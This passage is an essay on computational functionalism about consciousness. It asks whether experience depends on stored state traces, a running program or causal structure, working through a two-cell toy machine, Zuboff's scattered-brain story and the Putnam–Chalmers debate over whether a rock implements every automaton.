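# Computational functionalism about consciousness: stored data, running program or causal structure

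## The three candidates and the terms needed to compare them

Computational functionalism is the view that anything that carries out the right computation is conscious, whatever it is made of. A machine made of silicon, or even water pipes, would have the same experiences as a person if it carried out the same computation as that person's brain. The view goes back to papers the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. Consciousness here means experience. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) gives as examples tickles, pains, visual experiences and whatever it is like to ponder the fact that ice is made of water.

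A computation in a real machine involves a list of states that somebody could write down, a process that moves through those states under a rule, and a pattern of influence among the machine's parts. Computational functionalism leaves open which of these makes the difference between experience and no experience. The answer affects whether anyone could save the states of a conscious system to a disk and later join them into a stream, meaning a succession of experiences that belong together as one continuing experience.

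### From functional roles to machine tables

Functionalism, the wider doctrine, holds that a state is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays, not what it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. The firing of certain nerve fibres might play that role in humans, but a Martian in which some silicon process played it would also be in pain. Philosophers call this possibility of different physical states playing the same role multiple realisability.

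In *The Mind as Neural Software*, Piccinini distinguishes functionalism, which identifies the mind with the functional organisation of the brain, from computationalism, which holds that this organisation is computational. A person can hold either view without the other, and computational functionalism combines them. Piccinini's example of someone conflating the two is Paul Churchland, who argued that functionalism is false because the brain does not work like a Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and rewrites symbols on a tape according to a finite list of instructions). The argument fails because functionalism does not require the brain to be such a machine.

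Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, proposed as an empirical hypothesis that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, and used a machine table to explain what a functional state is. A machine table lists, for every possible combination of internal state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each output. Putnam calls a true statement that a system has distinct states related as the table requires a Description of the system, and the table gives the system's functional organisation relative to that Description. An organism can feel pain if it has a Description of the right kind. Such an organism is in pain when, and only when, some of its inputs fall in a special subset, roughly the signals from its damage sensors. Putnam added that no such organism may divide into parts that separately have Descriptions of this kind, so that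 a swarm of bees does not count as a single organism that feels pain.

Putnam argued against the rival view, that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, by comparing octopuses with mammals. For that view to be true, mammals, reptiles and molluscs in pain must all share one physical state that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The same must hold for hunger and every other psychological state. The view is false if even one psychological state is physically different in octopuses and mammals, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a state exists.

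A state in a machine table is defined only by its role in the table. In *What is functionalism*, Block illustrates this with a two-state device that registers whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. In S1, a 1 makes it emit "Odd" and go into S2, and in S2, a 1 makes it emit "Even" and go back to S1. Block defines S1 entirely by these relations, as the first of two states that are connected to each other, and to inputs and outputs, in this way.

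A machine table is more abstract than functional descriptions usually are. A valve lifter can be made of many materials, but it has to lift a valve, and Maudlin observes that a weak photon could not do that. A machine table specifies no physical task of that sort. On Maudlin's account, to implement a Turing machine a system needs only enough distinguishable physical states, the ability to react to the tape and change it, and enough physical structure to support the connections in the table.

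Putnam remarked in passing that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description, and he did not think this was a problem. Piccinini suspects that this idea helped lead Putnam to computational functionalism. He also points out that if mental states are computational only because everything is, the theory is uninformative about minds in particular. Later critics objected to the whole approach on the basis of a stronger claim, that any object runs any program.

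### What "the right computation" could mean

Definitions of computational functionalism differ on what kind of thing a computation is. Piccinini examines the slogan that the mind is the software of the brain. Other writers identify mental states with computational states. The online essay *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* defines the view as the thesis that phenomenal consciousness is the execution of a program. Software can sit unused on a disk for years, whereas an execution has a beginning and an end. Maudlin similarly distinguishes a capacity from its exercise. On the theory he criticises, a system that satisfies the right machine table is capable of consciousness, but it is conscious only while it runs the appropriate program on the appropriate tape.

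A *state* is the complete setting of a machine's parts at one step. A *trace* is the list of states a machine passes through, considered as data. A *program* is the rule that gives the next state for every possible state and input, including those that never occur. A *run* is a physical process that goes through the states in a trace because it follows a program. A *causal graph* is a diagram of which parts of a system influence which others from one step to the next. A *counterfactual* is a statement of what the system would have done if its state or input had been different. *Implementation* is the relation that holds between a physical system and a computation when the system carries out the computation.

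"Program" in this sense does not imply a stored file of instructions. As Piccinini points out, many computing mechanisms, including ordinary Turing machines, have no software and instead follow a rule built into their construction.

Consciousness might depend on stored data, a running program or causal structure. If it depends on stored data, the information in the states is enough, and a complete trace of a brain's states on paper would have whatever consciousness the brain had. If it depends on a running program, nothing is conscious until a physical process goes through the states under the right program. If it depends on causal structure, the parts of the system must affect one another in the right pattern.

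### A machine with two cells

Suppose a machine has two cells, A and B, each holding 0 or 1. The state 10 means that A holds 1 and B holds 0. At each step the new A is A XOR B, which is 1 if the cells differ and 0 if they match, and the new B is the old A. If the machine starts at 10, the cells differ, so the new A is 1. The old A was 1, so the new B is also 1, and the next state is 11. Now the cells match, so the next state is 01, and from 01 the machine returns to 10. The remaining state, 00, leads only to itself. Written as a table with one row for each state, the program has four rows, and a machine that starts at 10 uses three of them.

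Now build a player. It also has two cells, together with a recording of the list 10, 11, 01 and a counter that marks the current place in the list. At each step the counter moves on and sets the cells to the next entry. The two causal graphs look like this:

```
Two-cell machine          Player

A ---> new A              counter ---> new A
B ---> new A              counter ---> new B
A ---> new B              counter ---> new counter
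```

In the player, cells A and B influence nothing, but they hold the same digits as the machine's cells at every step of the recording. The two devices share only the trace of their cells, because the player's complete state also includes its counter. Somebody has to interfere to expose the difference, for example by setting both cells to 0 after the first step.

| | Two-cell machine | Player |
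|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| After the first step | 11 | 11 |
| Somebody sets both cells to 0 | 00 | 00 |
| After the second step | 00 | 01 |

The machine stays at 00 because its next state depends on its current one. The player goes on to 01 because that is the next entry in the list, regardless of what its cells hold. Their causal graphs differed even before the intervention, when their traces were the same.

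The same program can also run on systems with different causal graphs. A laptop could follow the two-cell rule by storing A and B as two bits in memory, fetching both into one processor and writing the results back. Its parts would be connected quite differently from the two cells.

Whether the player implements the two-cell program depends on what implementation requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* sets out several answers. The most permissive, the simple mapping account, requires only a way of pairing physical states with computational ones such that whenever the system is in a state paired with one computational state, it goes on to a state paired with the next. The player meets this requirement as far as its recording goes, because 11 follows 10, 01 follows 11, and 00 never occurs, so it cannot cause a mismatch. A counterfactual account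 also requires that the system would have made the right transitions from other states, and the player fails because it would have gone from 00 to 01. A causal account requires each physical state to bring about the next, and the player fails this too because its 10 does not produce its 11.

The same entry gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun. If we pair its successive temperatures with 0, 1, 0, 1, the simple mapping account implies that the rock implements a device that flips between two states. The causal account implies that it does not, because the sun, rather than the rock's previous state, causes each change in temperature.

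Chalmers (1994) argues in *On implementing a computation* that a physical system implements a computation when it has parts and states whose causal relations match the computation's formal relations. He also requires the system to divide into separate components that correspond to those in the formal description. The two-cell machine shows why someone might want this second requirement. If we treat its states as undivided wholes, as in Putnam's table, and leave out inputs and outputs, three states lead to one another in a ring and the fourth leads to itself. If a state is nothing more than its relations in the table, the three states in the ring, 10, 11 and 01, are interchangeable. They are no longer interchangeable once we divide each state into A and B, with each cell affecting the next step in its own way.

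### Influences that operated and influences that would have

"The pattern of causes" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* distinguishes claims that one particular event caused another, which philosophers call singular, token or actual causation, from general claims about what causes what. For a machine, *actual causation* covers the influences that operated on a particular occasion. The full set of counterfactuals also covers what the machine would have done from every other state. The causal-graph candidate therefore has two versions, and someone can accept one and reject the other.

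The formal tools for causation make the contrast fairly exact. Andreas and Guenther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, describe a causal model as a pair ⟨*M*, *V*⟩, where *V* records which events occur and *M* is a set of equations for how some events depend on others. For the first step of the two-cell machine:

*V*: A = 1, B = 0, new A = 1, new B = 1

*M*: new A = A XOR B, new B = A

A model of the player has the same *V* for the cells but a different *M*, in which both new values depend on the counter. The trace of the cells comes from *V*, and the counterfactuals come from *M*. Actual causation depends on both and is harder to work out than it looks.

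Many modern accounts of causation test whether the effect depends on the cause while holding certain other things fixed, sometimes at values those things never had. A simpler test asks whether the effect would have happened without the cause, but it goes wrong when there is a backup. In Andreas and Guenther's example, two neurons, *c* and *a*, both fire, and either alone would have made a third neuron, *e*, fire. Without *c*, *e* would have fired anyway, so by the simpler test *c* was not a cause. If *a* is held silent, though, whether *e* fires does depend on *c*.

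The two-cell machine can be changed in a similar way. Suppose it has a catch that springs only if both cells are at 0, and then sets both to 1 at the next step. The row for 00 now leads to 11. If the machine starts at 10, the catch never springs, so the trace is the same as before and the same signals pass between the same cells. Nothing has changed in what operated during the run, but the machine now runs a different program if counterfactuals count. It even has a different causal graph, because B can now affect B's next value, although that influence never operates during this run.

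The obvious test for causes, asking what would have happened otherwise, complicates this. If A had been 0 at the first step, the state would have been 00. In the plain machine, the new A would then have been 0 instead of 1, so A's value mattered. With the catch, the new A would have been 1 regardless, so A's value seems not to have mattered, and a part that never moved appears to have changed what caused what. If we hold the catch still, as it in fact was, the new A depends on the old A again. A defender of the actual-causation version therefore needs a more careful account of causation. Otherwise, what counts as a cause again depends on states the machine never reached, and the two versions are no longer distinct.

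If experience depends on actual causation, the catch makes no difference to it, but the player still lacks the causation that the machine has, because the player's cells never drive one another. If experience depends on the full set of counterfactuals, adding an idle catch could in principle change what a system experiences, or whether it experiences anything.

### The conscious tape

*The conscious tape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how even someone who believes in computational functionalism can be tempted by the stored data. Its author accepts a computational view of consciousness and admits to having switched back and forth between two incompatible versions of it.

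On one version, consciousness is computed as a sum is, so only the right output matters, whatever algorithm or machinery produces it. A brain produces its outputs over time, but a single static record could summarise them all, along with the inputs. If a Turing machine computes consciousness and writes its output on a tape, it seems that the tape is conscious. The author sees one way out, which is to say that an output loses its consciousness when somebody converts it to static form, even though both forms contain the same information (an observer could translate either into the other). But a computationalist already accepts that membrane potentials in neurons and the rotations of Tinkertoy wheels can be equivalent, and it is unclear why going from a moving record to a still one should be a bigger change than going from neurons to Tinkertoys.

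On the other version, consciousness is the computing itself, so how the machine gets its output matters. The author finds this more satisfying but thinks it gives up computationalism. In a computational analysis, an algorithm never has an extra effect that another algorithm with the same outputs lacks. If a side effect of the process seems to be missing from the tape, the representation on the tape is incomplete. Other kinds of analysis do look at the process, but the properties they find there seem wrong for explaining consciousness. A thermodynamic analysis counts the bits the machine erases and the heat it gives off, and the author can't believe that consciousness is a pattern of waste heat. Running time seems no better, since it would make slow software such as Windows Vista conscious.

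The objection to the second version depends on how computationalism is defined. The post follows Rapaport (1998), who holds in *How minds can be computational systems* that computationalism should be the thesis that cognition is computable, meaning that some algorithm computes the relevant function. He was writing about cognition, not experience. If computationalism is only this thesis, anything beyond the function's values is indeed irrelevant. Maudlin, however, says that the relations between a brain's inputs and outputs do not settle its mental properties, and that one has to examine how the brain produces the outputs from the inputs. Functionalists who take this view never agreed to treat all algorithms with the same output as equivalent, so they can say that consciousness is the computing without giving up any part of their position. To answer the post, they still have to say which feature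 of the process matters. The causal graph is an obvious candidate, but the post doesn't discuss it.

The replies to *The conscious tape* distinguish further cases within the first version. One commenter first imagined a tape holding only a small end result, such as a chess program's move, and thought it contained too little to be conscious, whereas a tape holding the entire history of the computation seemed to contain enough. Another objected that a full log of a program is not the program, but would grant that a machine replaying the log reproduces the original consciousness. In the two-cell case, the short tape holds 01, the long tape holds 10, 11, 01, and the replaying machine is the player. The choice between "computed" and "computing" does not settle what to say about the player, because replaying is a process rather than a static output, but it is not the process that produced the recording.

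## 1981: a scattered brain and a brain written in a book

The two-cell player gets all its states from a recording. Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) starts with a living brain and arrives at much the same device by small steps. It appeared in *The Mind's I*, an anthology edited by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The anthology also contains Hofstadter's dialogue *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain*, in which a brain exists only as numbers on paper.

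### How the brain comes apart

In Zuboff's story, a disease is destroying all of a young man's body except his nervous system. His scientist friends move his brain into a nutrient bath and use electrodes to give it the patterns of firing that pleasant situations would have produced. They learn these patterns by studying paid subjects. The friends all accept a "neural theory of experience", which holds that the activity of the nervous system determines whether a person has an experience and what it is like. On this theory, if the man's brain fires as it would have if he had looked through a hole in a frozen pond, he has the experience of looking through it.

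One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The friends consider running wires between the severed connections, so that neurons on each side can still make neurons on the other fire. A colleague named Cassander worries that closeness might be essential to a whole-brain experience, and the others ask how the hemispheres could know that wires connected them. The friends drop the plan because impulses sent across the gap, by wire or by radio, would arrive slightly late while everything inside each hemisphere ran at normal speed, which would garble the pattern.

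The friends could have slowed down the rest of the brain to match. Maudlin points out that a computer's clock can run as slowly as anyone likes, even at one cycle every thousand years, without changing the computation. He finds it very odd that an experience might then take billions of years, but he sees no way to turn this into an objection. So someone who thinks the program is what matters had no need to use anything more than wires.

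One of the friends, Bert, then proposes fitting each hemisphere with a cartridge that plays back the impulses it would have received from the other. Every neuron now fires exactly when it would have fired in the whole brain, but neither hemisphere affects the other. Cassander objects that they have given up actual causal connection.

We can do the same to the two-cell machine by cutting the links between A and B and giving each cell a cartridge with the digits that the other would have sent. A's cartridge holds 0, 1, 1 and B's holds 1, 1, 0. The cells still go through 10, 11, 01 and back to 10. But if A had held 0 at the start, the original machine would have put 0 in B at the next step, while B's cartridge would still have put 1 there.

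Since each hemisphere gets its impulses from a recording, the friends see no reason to play the two recordings at the same time. One laboratory can run its half of an experience a day after the other. The friends also stop caring which way the halves face. Then they cut the halves into smaller and smaller pieces until, ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. By then the attendants again assume that the neurons must fire in the right order, although nobody has argued for this.

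An attendant named Spoilar ends the project. He has replaced a worn-out neuron with a fresh one of the same type. Nobody objects, because metabolism replaces the matter in a neuron anyway. When a neighbour's bath breaks, Spoilar realises that his own neuron could stand in for the neighbour's. If location makes no difference, he doesn't need to move it. One neuron could do all the firing for its type, over and over. And since nothing in a neuron registers how often it has fired, or in what order, one neuron of each type firing once should be enough for every possible experience, and the neurons in anybody's head already do that much.

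| Stage | Firing pattern | Timing | Location | Causal links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wires between the halves | Kept, apart from the delay | Late between halves | Halves apart | Kept |
| Cartridges on the halves | Kept | Kept | Halves apart | Cut between halves |
| Halves run on different days | Kept within each half | Kept within each half | Halves apart | Cut between halves |
| One bath per neuron | Kept | Kept | Every neuron apart | All cut |
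| One neuron of each type fires once | Lost | Lost | Anywhere | All cut |

Apart from the delay, the wires are not a problem on any of the three views. The whole-brain experience ends when the cartridges are introduced if it depends on causal structure, and also if it depends on a running program, because the whole brain no longer follows its own rule. If stored data is enough, the cartridges and the separate baths are harmless. Even running the halves on different days may be harmless, since each cartridge lists what the other half sent and somebody could use the lists to match up the two records. But one firing of each type leaves no record of which neuron fired when, so even someone who thinks stored data is enough has no reason to agree with Spoilar all the way.

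In their "Reflections" after the story, Dennett and Hofstadter ask whether a similar argument would show that nobody needs books, because a printer could print the alphabet once and stop. They also imagine a man who claims to own an exact marble replica of Michelangelo's *David* but shows visitors an uncarved block, explaining that he hasn't unpacked it yet. In both comparisons, the material is there but the arrangement is missing. They describe the marble block as only a glancing blow against the story's argument, but suggest that the alphabet might show that the argument's conclusions are absurd. The alphabet comparison is a good objection to Spoilar's last step, but not to the cartridges, which keep the arrangement of the firings in time.

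### What Zuboff wanted to show

Zuboff meant the story as a reduction to absurdity. If the firings are enough regardless of what connects them, any experience could exist as unrelated events in unrelated places. That includes the experiences from which Spoilar learned that people have brains. He then has no reason to trust what he learned, and so no reason to believe the neural theory. Spoilar concludes that physiology undermines itself unless Cassander is right to some extent. To keep the neural theory, one must therefore restore at least one of the conditions that the friends dropped, but the story does not establish which. The argument also does not prove that the theory without those conditions is false, because a theory could be true even if believing it would take away everyone's grounds for believing it.

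The friends answer Cassander badly. They keep asking how a neuron could know about its distance from other neurons, or about what made it fire. But no neuron knows about the overall pattern of firing either, which the friends think is essential. They also say that the brain would report its experiences if they connected it to a mouth. But once every neuron has a cartridge, the mouth would move because a recording made the speech neurons fire, so the report would be evidence only of what somebody put in the recording. The mouth would keep following the recording even if a visitor interrupted with a question.

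Dennett and Hofstadter complain that the story says very little about how the recording would be made. They compare this to a case in which strikes close every television station and IBM sends out cartridges with ten channels of invented programmes. To fill the cartridges, IBM would have to film real actors or draw every frame, and drawing becomes hopeless as the pictures become more realistic. They think that in practice only the real world contains enough information for such a recording.

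To know what the right hemisphere would have sent to the left, somebody must either record a brain that sends it or calculate the answer. A person who thinks experience needs a running program can use this practical difficulty to argue that the experience took place then, in the recorded brain or in the calculation, and that the cartridges only repeat the results.

### Einstein's brain as a book

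In Hofstadter's dialogue, Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a book that records every neuron in Einstein's brain, with the numbers needed to calculate when each one would fire. To ask Einstein a question, a reader converts the words into firings of his auditory neurons. The reader then calculates by hand, neuron by neuron, which others would fire, and converts the firings that would have moved Einstein's mouth into a reply.

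The closed book contains a starting state and a rule for what happens next, like a sheet of paper with the two-cell machine's four-row table and the entry 10. The sheet fixes the machine's later states even though nobody has written them down, and a believer in stored data might say that this is enough. Einstein's book doesn't fix its later states, because they depend on what the reader asks. If the closed book contains an experience of conversation, it is hard to say which conversation. On the program view, it contains no experience at all because, like software on a disk, the program isn't running.

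Once the reader starts calculating, each new figure depends on earlier ones and would have been different if they had been, provided the reader calculates carefully. The reader is therefore running the program, though extremely slowly. It is less clear that the book and reader have the causal structure of the brain. Einstein's neurons acted on one another directly and many at a time, whereas the figures affect one another only through a person with a pencil. The laptop that runs the two-cell program differs from the two cells in the same way.

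The reader would not start to feel like Einstein, but this does not count against the program view. Maudlin addresses the point when discussing John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which describes a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols. The man understands no Chinese, and Searle infers that running a program does not produce understanding. Maudlin instead imagines a man carrying out by hand a program that is supposed to produce toothache. Nobody who believed the program worked would expect the man's own tooth to hurt, because the toothache would belong to a different mind. Any experience of Einstein's would likewise be separate from the reader's. This answers the objection, but it gives no reason to believe that the calculation produces an experience.

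If the reader writes out every state of one conversation and binds the pages, somebody else can turn them and find the same figures and replies in the same order. But the new reader doesn't work out any figure from another. The book only replays the recorded conversation, so a new question gets the old answer. (A much larger book could hold a prepared answer to every possible question. Block used this kind of case against theories based only on behaviour.) On the program view, any experience took place when the first reader did the calculation, and turning the finished pages adds none. If stored data is enough for experience, the finished pages have it even while the book is shut.

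### Maudlin's reply to Zuboff

Maudlin discusses the scattered brain in a long footnote to his 1989 paper. In his version, the scientists actually stretch the connections, and the neurons end up spread across the universe. He thinks the story is a problem only for people with a very weak notion of what counts as a pattern of neural activity.

He argues that a program specifies how the parts of a system would respond to one another. Suppose neuron A makes neuron B fire. In an intact brain, the two are linked so that B would not have fired if A had not. Once the cartridges are in place, B fires whatever A does. The scattered neurons therefore no longer implement the program, so a computationalist does not have to say that they are conscious.

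Maudlin adds that functionalists identify a neuron by its role. If a surgeon swapped two neurons in a brain, each would take over the other's role, so the same pattern would require each to fire when the other used to. The neurons in the baths have no roles, since nothing they do affects any other neuron. In his view, they therefore have no pattern of activity in the sense that matters. He even suggests that the story could support computationalism, because the scattered brain fails the test of computational structure, which is stricter than the friends' test.

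I think this is a good answer for the computationalist, at least once the brain is completely in pieces, but the earlier stages are harder to explain. When there are only two halves, the neurons within each half still drive one another, and each half responds to its cartridge as it would have responded to the other half. Everybody in the story already accepts that a whole brain can get its input from a machine, so each half could be running its own part of the program properly, even though nothing is running the whole. The footnote leaves open whether the man has two lesser experiences at this point or none, and at which later cut the last of them would end.

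Anyone who thinks that present activity alone fixes experience faces a bigger problem. Maudlin adopts a principle of this kind, the supervenience thesis, on which what someone experiences during a period depends entirely on the physical activity of that period. But his reply to the story appeals to what B would have done if A had been silent, and A wasn't silent.

The difficulty appears if we leave the brain whole and put a cartridge next to B that would supply the impulse if A's failed to arrive. A's impulse does arrive, so the cartridge stays idle, like the catch on the two-cell machine. But B would now have fired even without A, as it would in the scattered brain. If we put a standby cartridge next to every neuron, the brain no longer implements its old program, by the reasoning in the footnote. Yet its activity is the same as before, so on the supervenience thesis the experience must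 be the same too. The fact that the neurons would have fired anyway therefore can't be what takes the experience away.

A defender of the thesis must instead say that the scattered brain's activity differs from a whole brain's. In a whole brain an impulse passes from A to B, but in the scattered brain B's impulse comes from a cartridge. This is a difference in the relevant activity only if "activity" includes what causes the firings. If it means only the firings, the two brains are alike and the problem returns.

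Maudlin imagines an instrument that records every neuron in a brain, and says that researchers who obtained two matching recordings should infer the same conscious state both times. In his example, the only thing that may have changed between the recordings is a connection that played no part in the activity. The instrument would also give a matching recording for the scattered brain, which might seem to favour the narrow meaning. But in that case somebody has cut the connections that originally produced the activity, so Maudlin can consistently say that matching recordings are not enough.

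Maudlin also has a reason to prefer the wider meaning. A pain is a single, unified occurrence, and he thinks this suggests that the activity behind it must be connected too, "presumably" by causes. Neurons that each follow a separate cartridge are not connected in that way. This is only a suggestion, and he uses it to argue a different point, that an object with no causal contact with a system cannot affect what the system experiences. But the suggestion fits the end of the footnote, where he says that the active causal connections between the parts of the brain must count as well as the counterfactual ones.

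With that addition, the scattered brain is no longer a problem for someone who believes the supervenience thesis. But this reply relies on actual causation, and a program does not guarantee the right actual causation. The machine Maudlin describes in the main text of his paper has all the right counterfactuals, yet it actually goes through only a fixed sequence of movements.

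## From 1988: the argument that a rock runs every program, and the causal reply

By 1988 Putnam had turned against computational functionalism. He attacked it with a much stronger version of his early remark that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, he offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite table of states, like the two-cell machine. An open system, such as a rock, is one that its surroundings can affect.

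### Labelling a rock

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through Putnam's proof in detail before replying to it. The proof covers automata without inputs or outputs, and its main assumption is that the rock's physical state never repeats. Putnam argues that an ordinary system is never in the same maximal state (its total state, in perfect detail) twice, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock are always reaching it. Chalmers points out that signals from several sources might cancel out, but he grants the assumption because it would be bad enough if every system that never repeats implemented every automaton. Putnam also makes the less important assumption that physical change is continuous.

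Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:04, and the first four states of the two-cell machine, 10, 11, 01, 10. Let s1 be the set of all the maximal states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on. No maximal state repeats, so the sets don't overlap, and we can label them:

| Minute starting | The rock is in | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | 10 |
| 12:01 | s2 | 11 |
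| 12:02 | s3 | 01 |
| 12:03 | s4 | 10 |

The label 10 now stands for the physical state "s1 or s4", 11 stands for s2 and 01 for s3. During these four minutes the rock goes from 10 to 11, from 11 to 01, and from 01 back to 10, as the two-cell table requires. The same method works for a million steps or a table with a billion states, because we can always group the rock's physical states to match the table.

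The labels don't change with time, though people sometimes object that they do. Each label stands for a fixed set of physical states, and the clock only helped us pick out the sets. Others object that "s1 or s4" is not a natural state. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule such states out. The line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

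Putnam admitted that the proof does not extend to every automaton with inputs and outputs, because we can't label inputs and outputs however we like. He claimed instead that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton that has that behaviour. If so, functionalism amounts to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists had meant to improve on behaviourism by accounting for what happens inside the system.

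### Searle's wall, and why matching a trace is too cheap

Two years later, Searle made a similar claim with a much simpler argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, saying that his wall could count as running the word processor Wordstar under the right interpretation. *Searle's Argument*, a reconstruction in numbered premises, begins with the premise that multiple realisability implies universal realisability. Functionalists had welcomed the idea that a computation could be implemented in any material, and Searle thought this implied that it could be found in every object.

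Searle concluded that "syntax", meaning the symbols and rules of a computation, is not intrinsic to physics and exists only relative to an observer who describes things that way. In his view, the claim that a brain is a digital computer is therefore either trivially true, because just about anything is one, or a claim that nobody has made clear. He allowed in The New York Review of Books that somebody might yet make it clear.

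This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks stored data is enough for experience. Suppose a system has an experience whenever its states match the trace of a conscious brain. Take the trace of a dreaming brain that gets no outside signals. By Putnam's method, the rock matches that trace between 12:00 and 12:04, and it also matches the trace of every other dream. Every rock would then have the experiences in all of these dreams, whether or not anyone had stored the data.

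The marks in the paper trace were at least written as digits, whereas the rock's digits all come from our labels. Someone who holds the stored-data view could therefore try to limit how complicated the labels may be, but would then be conceding that a match alone is not enough.

The simple mapping account of implementation has the same problem, because it implies that Putnam's rock runs every program. Anyone who combines this account with computational functionalism must either accept that rocks have minds or give up the claim that running the right computation is enough for a mind.

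### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that implementation requires more than the right sequence. He revises the definition so that, for each row of the table saying that state P leads to state Q, the following must hold:

*If the system is in any physical state labelled P, this causes it to go into a physical state labelled Q.*

He reads the "if" as covering what would happen as well as what does happen. The rock fails in two ways.

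First, even the steps that the rock did take were unreliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock might have gone from s1 into some maximal state outside s2 that we never labelled. Putnam had argued that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, since an omniscient being could calculate one from the other. But he let this being also know what the surroundings would do during the next minute. Chalmers calls that illegitimate, because the next state follows trivially once all outside influences are given.

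Second, the two-cell table has a row for 00, and nothing in the rock corresponds to it. We could label some physical state that the rock never enters as 00, but we would have no reason to think that the rock would stay in states labelled 00 if it entered that state. Chalmers says that Putnam has matched a trace of the automaton and not its structure, an observation he credits to Joseph O'Rourke.

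Putnam answered some counterfactual objections by arguing that they rely on a vague notion of similarity. On one popular theory of causation, the rock's being in state 10 caused it to go into state 11 only if it would not have gone into 11 had it not been in 10. To judge this, we have to ask which possible situations are most similar to the actual one, and Putnam complained that "similar" is vaguer than the thing we are trying to explain. Chalmers's condition doesn't use similarity. It requires a system in state 10 to go into 11 however it got into 10, in all or perhaps most circumstances. He compares this to the law of gravity, which would not be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

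### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that his own condition is too easy to meet. Suppose that the rock contains a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever the surroundings do. Suppose that it also contains a *dial*, a part with many possible settings that stays wherever somebody puts it. Neither is rare. Radioactive decay might provide a clock, and marks on the surface could serve as a dial. Now label the combinations:

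| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | 10 | 11 | 01 | 10 |
| Dial at 2 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |

If the dial is at 1, the rock runs through the familiar cycle. If it had been set to 2, the rock would have stayed in 00, as the table requires. The clock makes every step reliable, and if it never runs out of new states, the labelling can continue forever. So this rock satisfies every counterfactual in the two-cell table. Changing the second row to 00, 11, 01, 10 would make the same rock satisfy the table of the machine with the catch, in which 00 leads to 11.

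Anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers attributes this to the simplicity of these automata. Without inputs, each state has only one successor, so the whole table consists of chains that end in loops, which he thinks is far too simple a structure to specify a mind. The two-cell player is like a videotape of his life, which he says could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system.

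Adding inputs only partly solves the problem. A system that records every input it receives is in a different physical state after every possible history, so we can label each history with whatever state the automaton would have reached. With a dial added, the system implements every automaton that has its input-output behaviour. For example, if a machine that outputs zero for every number has an input record and a dial, it also implements a machine that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way. Similarly, two people who behaved alike would count as mentally alike as long as each carried a video camera and a dial, which would make Putnam's charge of behaviourism almost right.

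### States made of separate parts

Chalmers's solution is to treat each state as a list of components. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, the table has a rule for how each component's next value depends on the earlier values. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions affect one another as the rules require. These conditions apply to every combination of values, including those that never occur.

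To run the two-cell machine, a system needs one region that holds A and another that holds B. If A's region holds 1, B's region must go to 1 next, and if A's region holds 0, B's region must go to 0, whatever B's region held before. A's region must go to 1 if the two values differed (10 or 01) and to 0 if they matched (11 or 00). That makes two conditions for B and four for A.

The clock and dial can't meet them. If the clock is A and the dial is B, B has to change from 0 to 1 at the first step, but a dial stays where it is. Two clocks can go through the states 10, 11, 01, 10 if we label the readings of one 1, 1, 0, 1 to match A, and the readings of the other 0, 1, 1, 0 to match B. But if somebody moves the second clock to its second reading before the start, the state is 11, and A should go to 0 next. The first clock still goes to its second reading, which we labelled 1, because neither clock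 affects the other.

The laptop running the two-cell program meets the condition as long as each bit has its own place in memory, so the machine's wiring does not have to look like a diagram of the program.

Chalmers also applies the idea to Searle's Chinese room. He holds that the marks on the paper have their own causal organisation, and that the person in the room only transmits the causal influences. If he is right, the person calculating the firings in Einstein's brain from a book can, together with the book, have the brain's causal structure at the level of the program.

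The new condition still lets in some strange cases. Suppose that each region of a device copies the complete contents of both regions at every step. Each region's record then contains the whole previous state, so we can label A's record with the answer to A XOR B and B's record with the old value of A. We do the calculation ourselves when we choose the labels, since the device only copies. Chalmers rules this out in practice because the records grow so fast. With two regions, they double in length at each step and are about 10³⁰ times as long after 100 steps. In his example with three components, the factor is about 5 × 10⁴⁷. He concedes that such a device shouldn't count even if it were possible, and suggests requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but doesn't work out the details.

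### Stopping the labels from doing the work

Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, argues that this loophole is more serious than Chalmers thought, because over a single step the devices can be as small and ordinary as a weighing scale. Suppose we put a one-gram weight on the scale if A is 1 and a two-gram weight if B is 1, so the pointer ends up at 0, 1, 2 or 3. If we label positions 1 and 2 as "1" and positions 0 and 3 as "0", the scale has computed A XOR B, with each weight in its own place. Mallah's own example uses more weights, each twice as heavy as the last, and labels that show whether a binary number is prime. We can also choose, for each weight, whether its absence means 0 or 1, so an empty scale can "compute" that seventeen is prime.

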